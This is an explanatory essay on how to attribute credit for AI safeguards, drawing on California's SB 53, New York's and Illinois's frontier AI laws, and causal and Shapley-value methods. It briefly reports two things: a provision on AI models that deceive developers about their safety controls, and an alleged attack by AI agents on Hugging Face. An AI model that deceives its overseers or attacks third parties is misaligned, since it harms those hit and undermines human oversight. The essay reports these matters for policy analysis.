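# Methods for attributing credit for AI safeguards to the actors who produced them

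## What it means to produce an AI safeguard

An AI safeguard is a rule, practice or technical measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. Examples include a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb, a company's practice of testing each new model for dangerous abilities before release, and a law that requires such tests. Attributing credit for a safeguard means working out who brought it about, and in what sense. The same problem arises with inventions and public health laws, but AI adds a complication because only a few companies can train the most powerful models. Those companies write their own safety rules, advise the legislators who write rules for everybody, and then comply with those rules.

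California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) shows the difficulty of saying who produced a safeguard. It requires the largest frontier developers (companies that train AI models near the limit of current capability) to publish a safety framework, a document stating which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In September 2025, while the bill awaited the governor's signature, its author, Senator Scott Wiener, wrote in the press release *What They Are Saying* that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary commitments on safety testing, and that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". Anthropic (2025) had endorsed the bill on 8 September, saying it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". A supporter of the bill put it more bluntly in KQED's *SF’s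 Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, describing safety testing and disclosure as "something that Anthropic actually already does".

Senator Wiener can rightly say that he wrote the law, even though Anthropic had a safety framework first. He never claimed that the legislature invented such frameworks. Anthropic never claimed that it could make a rival publish one, and it gave that limit as a reason for wanting the law. Without the law, it said, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programs to compete.

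Others can also claim credit. Two months earlier, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener had traced the bill's new provisions to a group of experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom convened in 2024. Three advocacy organisations, Encode AI, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the experts' report emphasised alignment with leading safety practices, so the provisions can also be traced back to the companies.

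### The stages of a safeguard's life

Asking which stage each claimant worked on clears up some of the confusion. A safeguard typically goes through six stages: proposal, technical development, first adoption, spread, codification and enforcement.

At the proposal stage, researchers, nonprofits and, to a lesser extent, legislators describe a measure and argue for it. Most proposals probably go no further. SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier AI and found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained this "kill switch".

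Technical development turns the proposal into a working safeguard. No one can follow the instruction "test the model for dangerous abilities" until someone has built a test that distinguishes a dangerous model from a harmless one. Developers' staff do this work, as do academics and evaluation nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI models can do. This stage can lag well behind the others. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), evaluation nonprofits including METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written prompts to restrain them.

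First adoption is when an organisation first uses the measure, and that organisation is nearly always a company. Anthropic, for example, dates its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to 2023. An early adopter also provides evidence about what the measure costs. KQED quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that other large companies could keep up their testing because Anthropic had done so while profitable and growing fast.

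Once a measure spreads, its causes become harder to trace. Companies copy each other, governments ask for pledges, and journalists and outside graders embarrass companies that lag behind. People also carry ideas between institutions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and, soon after the veto, began chairing a working group on the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped to lead another of the Code's groups and co-wrote the California experts' report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the California experts and now works at Anthropic. CSIS calls the process a "coevolution" of governments and companies, and doubts that Europe simply exported its rules to America. If that is right, "A copied B" will often be too simple an explanation, even when B came first.

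Codification means turning an existing proposal or practice into a binding rule or formal standard. Legislatures, governors and regulators do this, usually with advocates and company lobbyists involved, and they seldom just copy the original. According to Wiener, SB 53 was the first law anywhere to require developers to report a model that deceives them about its safety controls, where the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. Credit for a single law may therefore need to be divided among different people, clause by clause.

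Enforcement is the work of regulators, attorneys general and private litigants, who often rely on what journalists or whistleblowers have uncovered. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a suit against OpenAI. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's lawyers allege that agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days in July 2026, and that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections while it trains and tests its models. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. The lawyers cite California's long-standing statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. This matters for credit because an enforcer may use a general law that legislators passed long before anyone had thought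 of the safeguard at issue.

The six stages need not come in this order. A legislature can impose a measure that hardly any company has tried, and a lawsuit can push a company into a practice that no statute mentions.

### The main commitments and laws

Six instruments come up often in arguments about credit. Two are sets of company promises and four are laws, one of which has a voluntary code attached.

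In July 2023 the Biden White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had promised to test their systems before release, partly with the help of independent experts. Eight more companies joined on 12 September. The promises never had legal force, and the administration that obtained them left office in January 2025.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their most powerful models. CSIS counts 20 signatories and thinks the light wording probably reflects bargaining with the firms in the preceding weeks. The commitments are voluntary, and companies that break them face no penalty.

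**The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice.** The European Union enacted the AI Act in June 2024. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act as passed let the European Commission start fining these developers a year later. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that explains how a company can meet the duties.

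Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. Developers must publish a safety framework if their annual revenue is above $500 million and their models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

**New York's RAISE Act.** The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the amendments aligned the act with California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act takes effect on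 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third such state law and the first to make developers hire an independent auditor every year. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties for large developers start only on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

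Credit for New York's RAISE Act depends on which version is meant. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Yet New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act three months before California's passed SB 53, and the Future of Privacy Forum traces the New York bill to the vetoed SB 1047. The two accounts are consistent if they refer to different versions of the act. SB 1047 inspired the bill that New York's legislators passed in 2025, and SB 53 shaped the text that Hochul signed in 2026.

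### Four questions that get confused

"Who produced this safeguard?" can mean at least four things.

Origination means proposing or building a safeguard for the first time. Dated documents can often settle who was first, provided that one specifies whether "first" means first to propose, build or adopt.

In one sense, an actor produced a safeguard if it would not have existed as early or as widely without them. The first actor to build a safeguard may not meet this test, since somebody else might have done the same thing a month later. The formal versions of this counterfactual test come from the theory of causation.

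Credit for making a safeguard general or binding may go to the actors who spread it from one organisation to many, or who turned a promise to adopt it into a requirement.

Carrying out a safeguard takes people to run the tests, write the reports, staff the hotline and check the results, but press releases seldom mention these people.

In the dispute over SB 53, Anthropic addressed who was first and who carried out the safeguard, while Wiener addressed who made it binding. Neither had shown whose contribution changed the outcome, although Anthropic's warning that companies might "dial back" is in effect a prediction about that.

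Independent audits show how much the answer to who produced a safeguard can depend on what "produced" means. Among the state bills that CSIS compared, Wiener's SB 1047 was the first to require them, in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. Legislators added outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's original bill also contained it, but negotiators removed it after fierce opposition. Illinois kept the requirement, so the Illinois General Assembly and Pritzker made it binding. Nobody has carried out an audit under that law yet because the duty begins in 2028, and the auditing firms that will do so may not have started this kind of work.

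It is harder to establish who made the difference. The obvious candidates are the people who kept the audit clause in the Illinois bill when their counterparts elsewhere had given way, but they cannot be identified from the enacted text. California and New York are less obvious candidates. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes the act as modelled on those two states' laws. Both states dropped audits from their own laws, but if Illinois legislators would have had no bill to attach an audit clause to without those models, both helped to bring about the Illinois audits. This is an inference from the sequence of events, and testing it would take evidence from inside the Illinois negotiations.

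### Why the answer matters

Credit claims are most commonly used in the argument over regulation and self-regulation. To conclude that a law was unnecessary because companies adopted safety frameworks before any law required them to, one also needs to know why they acted and how many did. A company that adopts a safeguard because it expects a law, which is called anticipatory compliance, would lose that reason if the prospect of a law went away. Many companies can adopt a safeguard while most of the firms that a law would cover do not. CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

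There is also reason to doubt that legislatures produced the safeguards and could produce more by passing stricter laws. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This suggests that voluntary practice contributes to regulation as much as it serves as an alternative, since legislators found it easier to require what some companies were already visibly doing. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reaches a similar position in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which presents compulsory transparency as the right starting point because it holds developers to safety commitments.

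A donor choosing between an evaluation nonprofit, an advocacy group and a team of litigators should care mainly about whose work changed the outcome, and little about who was first. If several groups were about to propose the same measure independently, funding one of them would have brought it forward only slightly. Donors also risk double counting. CSIS reports that many of the same civil society organisations worked on both the European Code and the American state bills, in some cases with money from the same philanthropic sources. Each could truthfully report a part in every success, so a donor who added up the reports would count the same safeguard several times.

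Knowing who produced a safeguard also helps to predict what happens when an actor withdraws, which is sometimes very little. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined the frontier by the amount of computing used in training. The Trump administration has abandoned that approach, but most of the state bills still take their threshold from the order. Once state legislatures had adopted the threshold, it no longer depended on the White House.

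The state laws may face that test next. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026, a House Republican and a House Democrat proposed a draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws, while giving the federal government power to block unsafe models.

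If Congress overrode the state laws, what each company kept publishing would depend on why it publishes it now. Anthropic has argued that SB 53 keeps voluntary commitments from being "abandoned quietly" as competition intensifies, which implies that at least some companies would abandon them without the law. Anthropic's own motives would be unusually easy to check because it maintains a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other legal requirements, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separately as a voluntary policy. An override would remove much of the compliance framework's purpose, and what then happened to the Responsible Scaling Policy would show how much the company had been doing voluntarily.

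## Counterfactual tests and the division of credit

A federal override of the state laws would test credit claims more directly than is usually possible. Saying that a company or a legislature produced a safeguard means comparing the actual world with one in which that actor did something else, and nobody can observe that other world. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have found ways to make the comparison less arbitrary, and game theorists have a method for dividing credit among several actors who deserve it.

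### The but-for test

Courts deciding who must pay for an injury usually ask whether it would have happened but for the defendant's act. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern traces this idea to David Hume in 1748. The same test can be applied to a safeguard by imagining history without one actor's contribution, with everything else unchanged, and asking whether the safeguard would still exist. Anthropic was clearly necessary for its own Responsible Scaling Policy, since no other organisation could have adopted a policy on its behalf. It is much less clear whether Anthropic was necessary for safety frameworks as an industry practice, because another company might have published one soon afterwards.

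The but-for test fails under overdetermination, where two or more causes would each have been enough alone. In Halpern's illustration, lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have started the fire. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had been absent, so by the but-for test neither caused the fire. Similarly, suppose a chatbot company settles a lawsuit by agreeing to check its users' ages, and in the same week a statute takes effect that requires the same checks. Either the settlement or the statute would have been enough to make the company act, so each gets zero credit, although there would be no age checks if both were absent.

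The but-for test also fails under pre-emption, when one cause acts before another that would have produced the same result. Halpern borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Intuitively, Suzy is to blame, but she fails the but-for test because the bottle would have broken without her. A company that limits teenagers' use of its chatbot in March, when a legislature was certain to impose the limit in June, is in the same position as Suzy.

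AI safeguards often have several independent backers. The Seoul commitments, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, for example, all push the same few companies to document how they handle dangerous AI abilities. The more independent backers a safeguard has, the less credit each gets under a but-for test, and sometimes no one gets credit for a measure that everyone wanted.

### Repairs from law and computer science

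The best-known repair in law is the NESS test, which stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result, and that would not have been enough without it. The lawsuit, together with a company that obeys its settlements, was enough to produce age checks, but the company's obedience alone was not. The same reasoning applies to the statute, so the lawsuit and the statute are both causes. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, argue that this criterion should replace the but-for test, which they describe as dominant in law, philosophy and economics. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, though critical of the test, call Wright's account the most successful and influential recent work in the area.

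It is hard to say which conditions a set must include to be "sufficient". Halpern discusses a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoned tea is normally enough to kill whoever drinks it, so Claire seems to pass the test for a death that David caused. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela's being alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that there is then no obvious place to stop adding conditions, such as Pamela's lack of immunity or the absence of an antidote. Anyone who gives a legislature credit for a bill that "would have done the job anyway" faces the same problem. Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047, but their votes were not sufficient because Newsom vetoed it.

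Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* tries to remove the vagueness by requiring an explicit model. The investigator lists the relevant facts as variables and writes an equation for each fact that depends on others. In the forest example, "fire" is true if either "lightning" or "match" is true. If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation requires both. The investigator can then set any variable and recalculate the others. Roughly, A is a cause of B if both occurred and B depends on A under some setting of the other facts. Lightning qualifies because the fire depends on it once the match is set to "not dropped".

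That condition alone would also make Billy a cause, since the bottle's shattering depends on his throw when Suzy doesn't throw. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a restriction that, with A in place, B must still occur when any facts along the path from A to B return to their actual values. If we remove Suzy's throw but keep the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws, so his throw was not a cause.

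This works only because the model has a variable for whose rock hit. Halpern concludes more generally that anyone who argues that one candidate pre-empted another must point to a fact that would have been different if the other had been the real cause. In a shooting, it might be the side on which the bullet entered. For a safeguard, it might be the date on which engineers started work, or a detail in the company's policy that otherwise appears only in the pending bill. Bayesian methods can then weigh such facts by how likely each story makes them. Without such a fact, "we did it before the law" and "they did it because of the law" fit the same sequence of dates equally well.

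A refinement by Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock applies directly to the dispute over SB 53. In their example, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee, a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the man survives. Under the original definition, the antidote was a cause of his survival, because he would have needed it if there had been poison. To avoid this result, Halpern and Hitchcock rank possible worlds by how normal they are and ignore contingencies that are too far-fetched. In the SB 53 case, a company that already publishes a safety framework takes the place of the assassin, and a law that requires it to publish takes the place of the antidote. Whether the law is a cause of continued publication depends on whether abandoning the framework was a realistic option. Anthropic's "dial back" warning amounts to a claim that it was.

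The definitions also treat chains of causes differently. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers 2020) sets out the full NESS account, under which a cause of a cause is itself a cause. If the failure of SB 1047 led to the California experts' report, and the report led to SB 53, then SB 1047 was a cause of SB 53. Halpern and Pearl's definition does not guarantee this. Halpern gives the example of a patient with a non-fatal illness. One dose of a medicine would cure him, and two would kill him. Monday's doctor gives him a dose, so Tuesday's doctor gives him none, and this keeps him alive. Yet Monday's dose did not cause him to be alive on Wednesday, because without it Tuesday's doctor would have treated him and he would have lived. Likewise, California might have passed some transparency law in 2025 even if SB 1047 had never existed, and showing every link in the chain would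 not rule that out.

### Degrees of responsibility

All these tests give a yes-or-no answer, which Chockler and Halpern turn into a number in *Responsibility and Blame*. An actor who was not a cause has responsibility 0, and one who was a cause has responsibility 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the actor became decisive. If a candidate wins by six votes to five, every vote for the winner is decisive, so k is 0 and each of the six voters has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has responsibility 1/6.

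Removing the statute alone would make the lawsuit decisive for the age checks, so k is 1 and the lawsuit has responsibility 1/2, as does the statute. In the bottle story, Chockler and Halpern give Suzy responsibility 1/2 and Billy 0.

These numbers measure how near each actor came to being decisive, so they need not add up to 1. The eleven voters' shares of 1/6 total nearly 2, and the shares of the six voters in the close election total 6. The formula also does not account for the size of each actor's contribution, and Halpern calls it "admittedly a naive definition". Suppose one voter controls 1,000 votes and can split them, while an ally controls a single vote. The ally still gets 1/2, because it takes only one change, in how the big voter splits the block, to make the ally's vote decisive. By this measure, a small nonprofit that sent one letter could match an organisation that ran a year-long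 campaign.

Investigators will often be unsure which kind of case they face. For such uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern average responsibility over the possible cases, weighted by probability, and call the result the degree of blame. Suppose three cases are equally likely: the lawsuit played no part in the age checks, the lawsuit and the statute would each have been enough alone, or both were necessary. The lawsuit's responsibility in these cases is 0, 1/2 and 1, so its expected responsibility is 1/2. This example adapts their definition by using the investigator's beliefs instead of those of the person who acted.

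### Shapley values

A funder or a historian may want shares that add up to the whole. The Shapley value, which takes its name from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, provides them. Imagine the actors joining one at a time, and note how much each adds on joining. Then average over every possible order. As a formula, the share of actor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

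where n is the number of actors, the sum runs over every group S that leaves i out, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is what the group would have achieved without anybody else. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S have joined before i.

In an example with invented numbers, a company C, a legislature L and a group of researchers R all contributed to an existing safeguard. An investigator estimates the probability that it would exist today if only some of them had acted.

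| Nobody | C | L | R | C and L | C and R | L and R | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |

The but-for effect of each actor is 1 minus the probability of the safeguard without that actor. This is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for the company, 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for the legislature, and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for the researchers. Each figure is the probability that would have been lost without that actor, but they sum to 1.3, so they cannot be shares of a single safeguard. For the Shapley shares, the six orders give the following additions.

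| Order of joining | C adds | L adds | R adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, L, R | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C, R, L | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| L, C, R | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| L, R, C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| R, C, L | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| R, L, C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

The averages sum to 1, apart from rounding. The researchers could have achieved nothing alone, but they get 0.13 because they improved the chances of whoever was already at work.

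*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) brought the method to wide notice among effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers). The post lists the properties that make the method attractive. The shares sum to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, the order of events makes no difference, and an actor who never adds anything gets nothing. Its clearest example is the independent invention of calculus. Newton and Leibniz each get zero but-for credit, since either would have invented it without the other, but each gets a Shapley share of one half. The lawsuit and the statute work the same way. Whichever joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each averages 1/2 over the two possible orders.

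The measures part company in other two-actor cases.

| Case | But-for effect | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both acts were necessary | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Either was enough, and both took effect | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Either was enough, and one got there first | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The bottom row shows a weakness of the Shapley value, which depends only on what each group could have achieved and so gives Billy as much credit as Suzy. Sempere accepts a milder version of this result. In one example, a charity spends $1 million on bed nets, and a government department would have spent $500,000 on nets if the charity had not. The department spends nothing, yet its Shapley value is $250,000, leaving the charity with $750,000.

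A legislature that had a bill ready when a company acted would get credit in the same way. This seems fair if the company acted because it anticipated the bill. If the company had never heard of the bill, the legislature would get credit for a safeguard it had no part in. The Shapley calculation gives the same result in both cases, so an investigator has to establish which one occurred before doing the arithmetic.

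### Earlier and wider

Asking whether a safeguard would have existed without a given actor is often too crude, because somebody would probably have eventually written a safety framework or tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. For policy, it usually matters more how many months earlier the safeguard came because of that actor, and how many more companies it covered.

The settlement requires age checks at one company from March, and the statute requires them at that company and nine others from the following January. By the end of the statute's first year, the two together produce 130 company-months of age checks, ten from the defendant before January and 120 from all ten companies from January on. Without the lawsuit there would have been 120, so its but-for effect is 10. Without the statute there would have been 22, all from the defendant, so the statute's but-for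 effect is 108. The remaining 12 company-months are the defendant's checks from January on, which both the settlement and the statute require. Only these 12 are overdetermined, and the Shapley value splits them evenly, giving the lawsuit 16 and the statute 114.

The yes-or-no version gave each half the credit for the defendant's age checks. Measured in months of age checks, the lawsuit gets about an eighth of a larger total, for bringing the checks forward at one company. A month of checks protects more people at a service with a hundred million users than at a start-up, so an investigator should weight the months by user numbers where they are available.

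Originators also get some credit for timing. A researcher who publishes a test one month before a rival would have has no but-for effect on whether the test exists, but makes it available a month sooner. If ten companies were waiting to use it, that comes to ten company-months of earlier access.

### Building a credible alternative history

Every number so far depends on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise, and it is easy to choose a convenient one. Political scientists have the same problem when they study wars and revolutions, which are too rare for statistical analysis. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, observes that scholars routinely test causal claims against imagined cases in which the supposed cause is absent, although the standing of this method is unclear. Critics complain that writers choose whichever turning point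 suits them and then invent the consequences. Three rules limit this freedom, and SB 53 is a good case to apply them to.

A counterfactual test should change as little history as possible. In Halpern and Pearl's models, an intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Many philosophers similarly define a counterfactual by the closest possible world in which its "if" clause is true. For SB 53, the smallest change is a veto like the one that stopped SB 1047. Removing Senator Wiener from history is a much larger change because it also removes SB 1047 and perhaps the expert group, so we learn little from it about SB 53 in particular.

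A counterfactual should be consistent with known facts. A veto of SB 53 in September 2025 would not have changed Anthropic's 2023 policy, the New York legislature's vote of June 2025, or the European duties that began in August 2025. So it would be wrong to claim that without SB 53 the largest developers would have had no legal duty to evaluate their models.

A counterfactual test should state what would have happened without the safeguard. Without California's SB 53 to copy, Governor Hochul might have signed New York's stricter original bill, negotiated different amendments or refused to sign. Anthropic would probably have kept publishing its framework, at least for a while. A less willing company might have stopped, or might have published only what the European Code called for. If these guesses are right, SB 53 made little difference to whether Anthropic had a framework in 2026, but more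 difference to the reluctant companies and to the wording of the New York and Illinois laws.

The main advantage of writing these guesses down is that someone with better evidence can reject one without rejecting the others. It also helps to apply the same counterfactual test to rival claimants. An advocacy group that assumes companies would have done nothing without pressure should ask whether legislators would have acted without the companies' example.

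### Who counts as a player

Shapley shares change with the list of actors, even when nobody acts differently. In the invented example, suppose the legislature has two chambers and can act only if both agree. If the chambers are counted as separate players, they get about 0.17 each, which raises the legislature's total from 0.28 to 0.33. The company's share drops from 0.58 to 0.55 and the researchers' from 0.13 to 0.12.

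The effect can be much larger. Sempere imagines an Indian state that vaccinates three million people and a nonprofit whose reminders bring in another 500,000. If the government counts as one player, the nonprofit's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the share falls to about 45,000. The post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) raises a related objection. If you pay $100 to have life-saving medicine delivered, you share the credit when a person delivers it but keep it all when a robot does, and it is hard to see why that difference should matter.

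Defenders of the Shapley value know that it depends on how actors are grouped. Manheim, in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, called it "indisputably correct" for cases of cooperation, but added in a footnote that it is unique only after someone decides whether to credit groups or individuals. Halpern's own definition of causation depends in a similar way on the choice of model, which he regards as a strength because it moves the argument to which model describes the world better. After a drunk teenager dies on a sharp bend, a road engineer and a politician will reasonably pick out different causes, since they can change different things. For credit claims, the practical lesson is to report the shares under more than one sensible grouping. The grouping hardly matters if the company gets between 0.55 and 0.58 whichever way the legislature is counted, but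 it matters a great deal if a nonprofit's share falls by four-fifths.

Guessed values cause a similar problem. The but-for effects in the example use four of the eight probabilities, but the Shapley shares use all eight, including the chance that the company would have acted if neither the legislature nor the researchers had. That number is about the hardest to estimate because it describes the world furthest from the real one. If it were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the but-for effects would stay the same, but the Shapley shares would shift to 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. The researchers would lose a quarter of their credit because of a guess about the company. The number of guesses also doubles with each new actor, so ten actors would require 1,024. Two decimal places are fine for showing how the method works, but a real case will rarely support more than a rough ranking.

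### Credit for the past and advice for the future

Before effective altruists took up the Shapley value, Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, attacked the simpler idea that each person who joins in a good act does an equal share of the good. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Four others are ready to do this, and you could either join them or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. If you join, your share is a fifth of a hundred, or twenty lives. Counting shares therefore implies that you should join, and the ten people die even though the miners would have been saved without you. In another version, you are one of the four rescuers, all four are necessary, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share is now twenty-five, so counting shares implies that you should leave, which saves fifty people but lets the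 hundred miners die. Parfit concludes that you should do whatever results in the greatest benefit to people, regardless of how many others are also part of the cause.

In these examples the Shapley share of the rescue is the same as Parfit's equal share, so the objection also applies to the Shapley value. If four sponsors will certainly get a bill through, an advocacy group should do something else instead of becoming the fifth, even though joining would earn it a share of the credit for the law.

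Sempere gives a counterexample to the but-for rule. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P needs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, while projects Q and R each need $1,000 and do 10 units. If both give to P, each has a but-for effect of 15, more than the 10 from funding Q or R. So both choose P and produce 15 units of good, when funding Q and R would have produced 20. Under Shapley values, each gets credit for only 7.5 units from P, so they fund Q and R.

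The reply is that this depends on Bob's choice still being open. If Bob has already paid for P, Alice should complete it, because she adds 15 there and only 10 elsewhere, while a naive Shapley calculation would have her choose Q. In the discussion under Manheim's post, one commenter argued that people whose decisions are settled should not count as players. Alice is then the only player, and her Shapley value equals her but-for effect. Another answered that the but-for rule can be saved just as easily, by correctly estimating what the others will do. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* makes the same defence with four rescuers who could each save fifty people alone or save a hundred by working together. If one leaves and the other three then save fifty each, leaving saves a hundred more lives, so it is the right choice under the but-for rule.

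Manheim's example is the Covid vaccines. Three Western vaccines won approval at about the same time, so each made little difference given the other two. If each team had started with an independent 50 per cent chance of success, each would have had a 12.5 per cent chance of being the only one to succeed. Those chances add up to 37.5 per cent across the three teams, although the chance of getting at least one vaccine would have been 87.5 per cent. Manheim concluded that funders who reason this way would undervalue the work. The Shapley value gives each team a third of the 87.5 per cent, or about 29 per cent.

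A commenter then showed that Shapley values can also lead to overspending. Suppose success is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2. The expected net gain is 2 units with one team, 2 with two teams, and 1 with three. Yet with three potential teams, each has a positive Shapley value of one third of a unit, so all three go ahead. Another commenter replied that teams should compare this third of a unit with the other things they could do, not with doing nothing. Manheim eventually agreed that the matter was "more complex than Shapley values". Three nonprofits deciding whether to build the same test for dangerous abilities could easily face this problem, and if they share a goal, they would do better to talk to each other than to calculate shares.

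Much of this disagreement goes away once credit is separated from advice, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the 2026 post. The post attacked the philosopher Leif Wenar, who had asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a child when the inventors of the bed net and the child's mother also played a part. The reader observed that Wenar was asking how to divide credit fairly, while Parfit's rule is about what to do. Shares of credit have to add up to the whole, but a decision rule has no such constraint, so two rescuers can each correctly believe that a life depends on them.

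Shapley shares are a reasonable way to write the history of a jointly produced safeguard, as long as analysts disclose how they grouped the actors and which values they guessed. They are a poor guide for deciding the next grant, because that decision depends on what a group would do with more money and whether somebody else would do it anyway.

Counterfactual tests and the division of credit affect each other when credit brings rewards. If funders pay only for but-for effects, each group has a reason to insist that nobody else would have acted, and to wait for others to commit before completing the job. In Sempere's example, Alice waits until Bob has paid and then claims all 15 units. Paying for Shapley shares removes that incentive, but it also rewards the fifth rescuer on the platform.

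## Dated documents: first proposals and later laws

The company-months in the age-check example were easy to count because the example gave the dates. For a real safeguard, somebody has to find out when each company started, what exactly it started doing, and who had already asked for it. A priority record lists these events by date, from the first proposal of a safeguard to the latest law that requires it. The dates can rule out some causes, because an act cannot have caused something that happened before it, although people's expectation of the act may have. The dates alone do not show that an earlier act caused a later one.

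The published safety framework is a good worked example because its history is documented from company essays in early 2023 to an Illinois statute in July 2026.

### Building a priority record

The first step is to decide what counts as the same safeguard. In late 2023 the UK government published a list of companies' AI safety policies that included Amazon, Google DeepMind and Inflection. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a later list of which companies have published a framework for severe risks, shows Inflection as having none and dates Google DeepMind's to May 2024. Both lists are correct, but by METR's, Google DeepMind adopted the safeguard half a year later than by the government's, and Inflection never adopted it.

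Even the narrower definition covers different kinds of documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve company policies on nine elements. All twelve describe some protection for released models. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protections, and eight state conditions for halting development. So twelve companies have adopted the safeguard if it means a public document about severe risks, but only eight have if the document must include conditions for halting development. Recording each element separately is safer.

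The second step is to find the earliest dated statement of each element, and the third is to record each adoption from the document itself, with its version and date. Zhu did this for the twelve frameworks in *Silent Revision* (2026). Zhu listed the versions from the companies' own pages and announcements, used other people's trackers only as leads, and never inferred a version from a gap in the numbering. Zhu also kept a copy of every file and its hash, a code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file.

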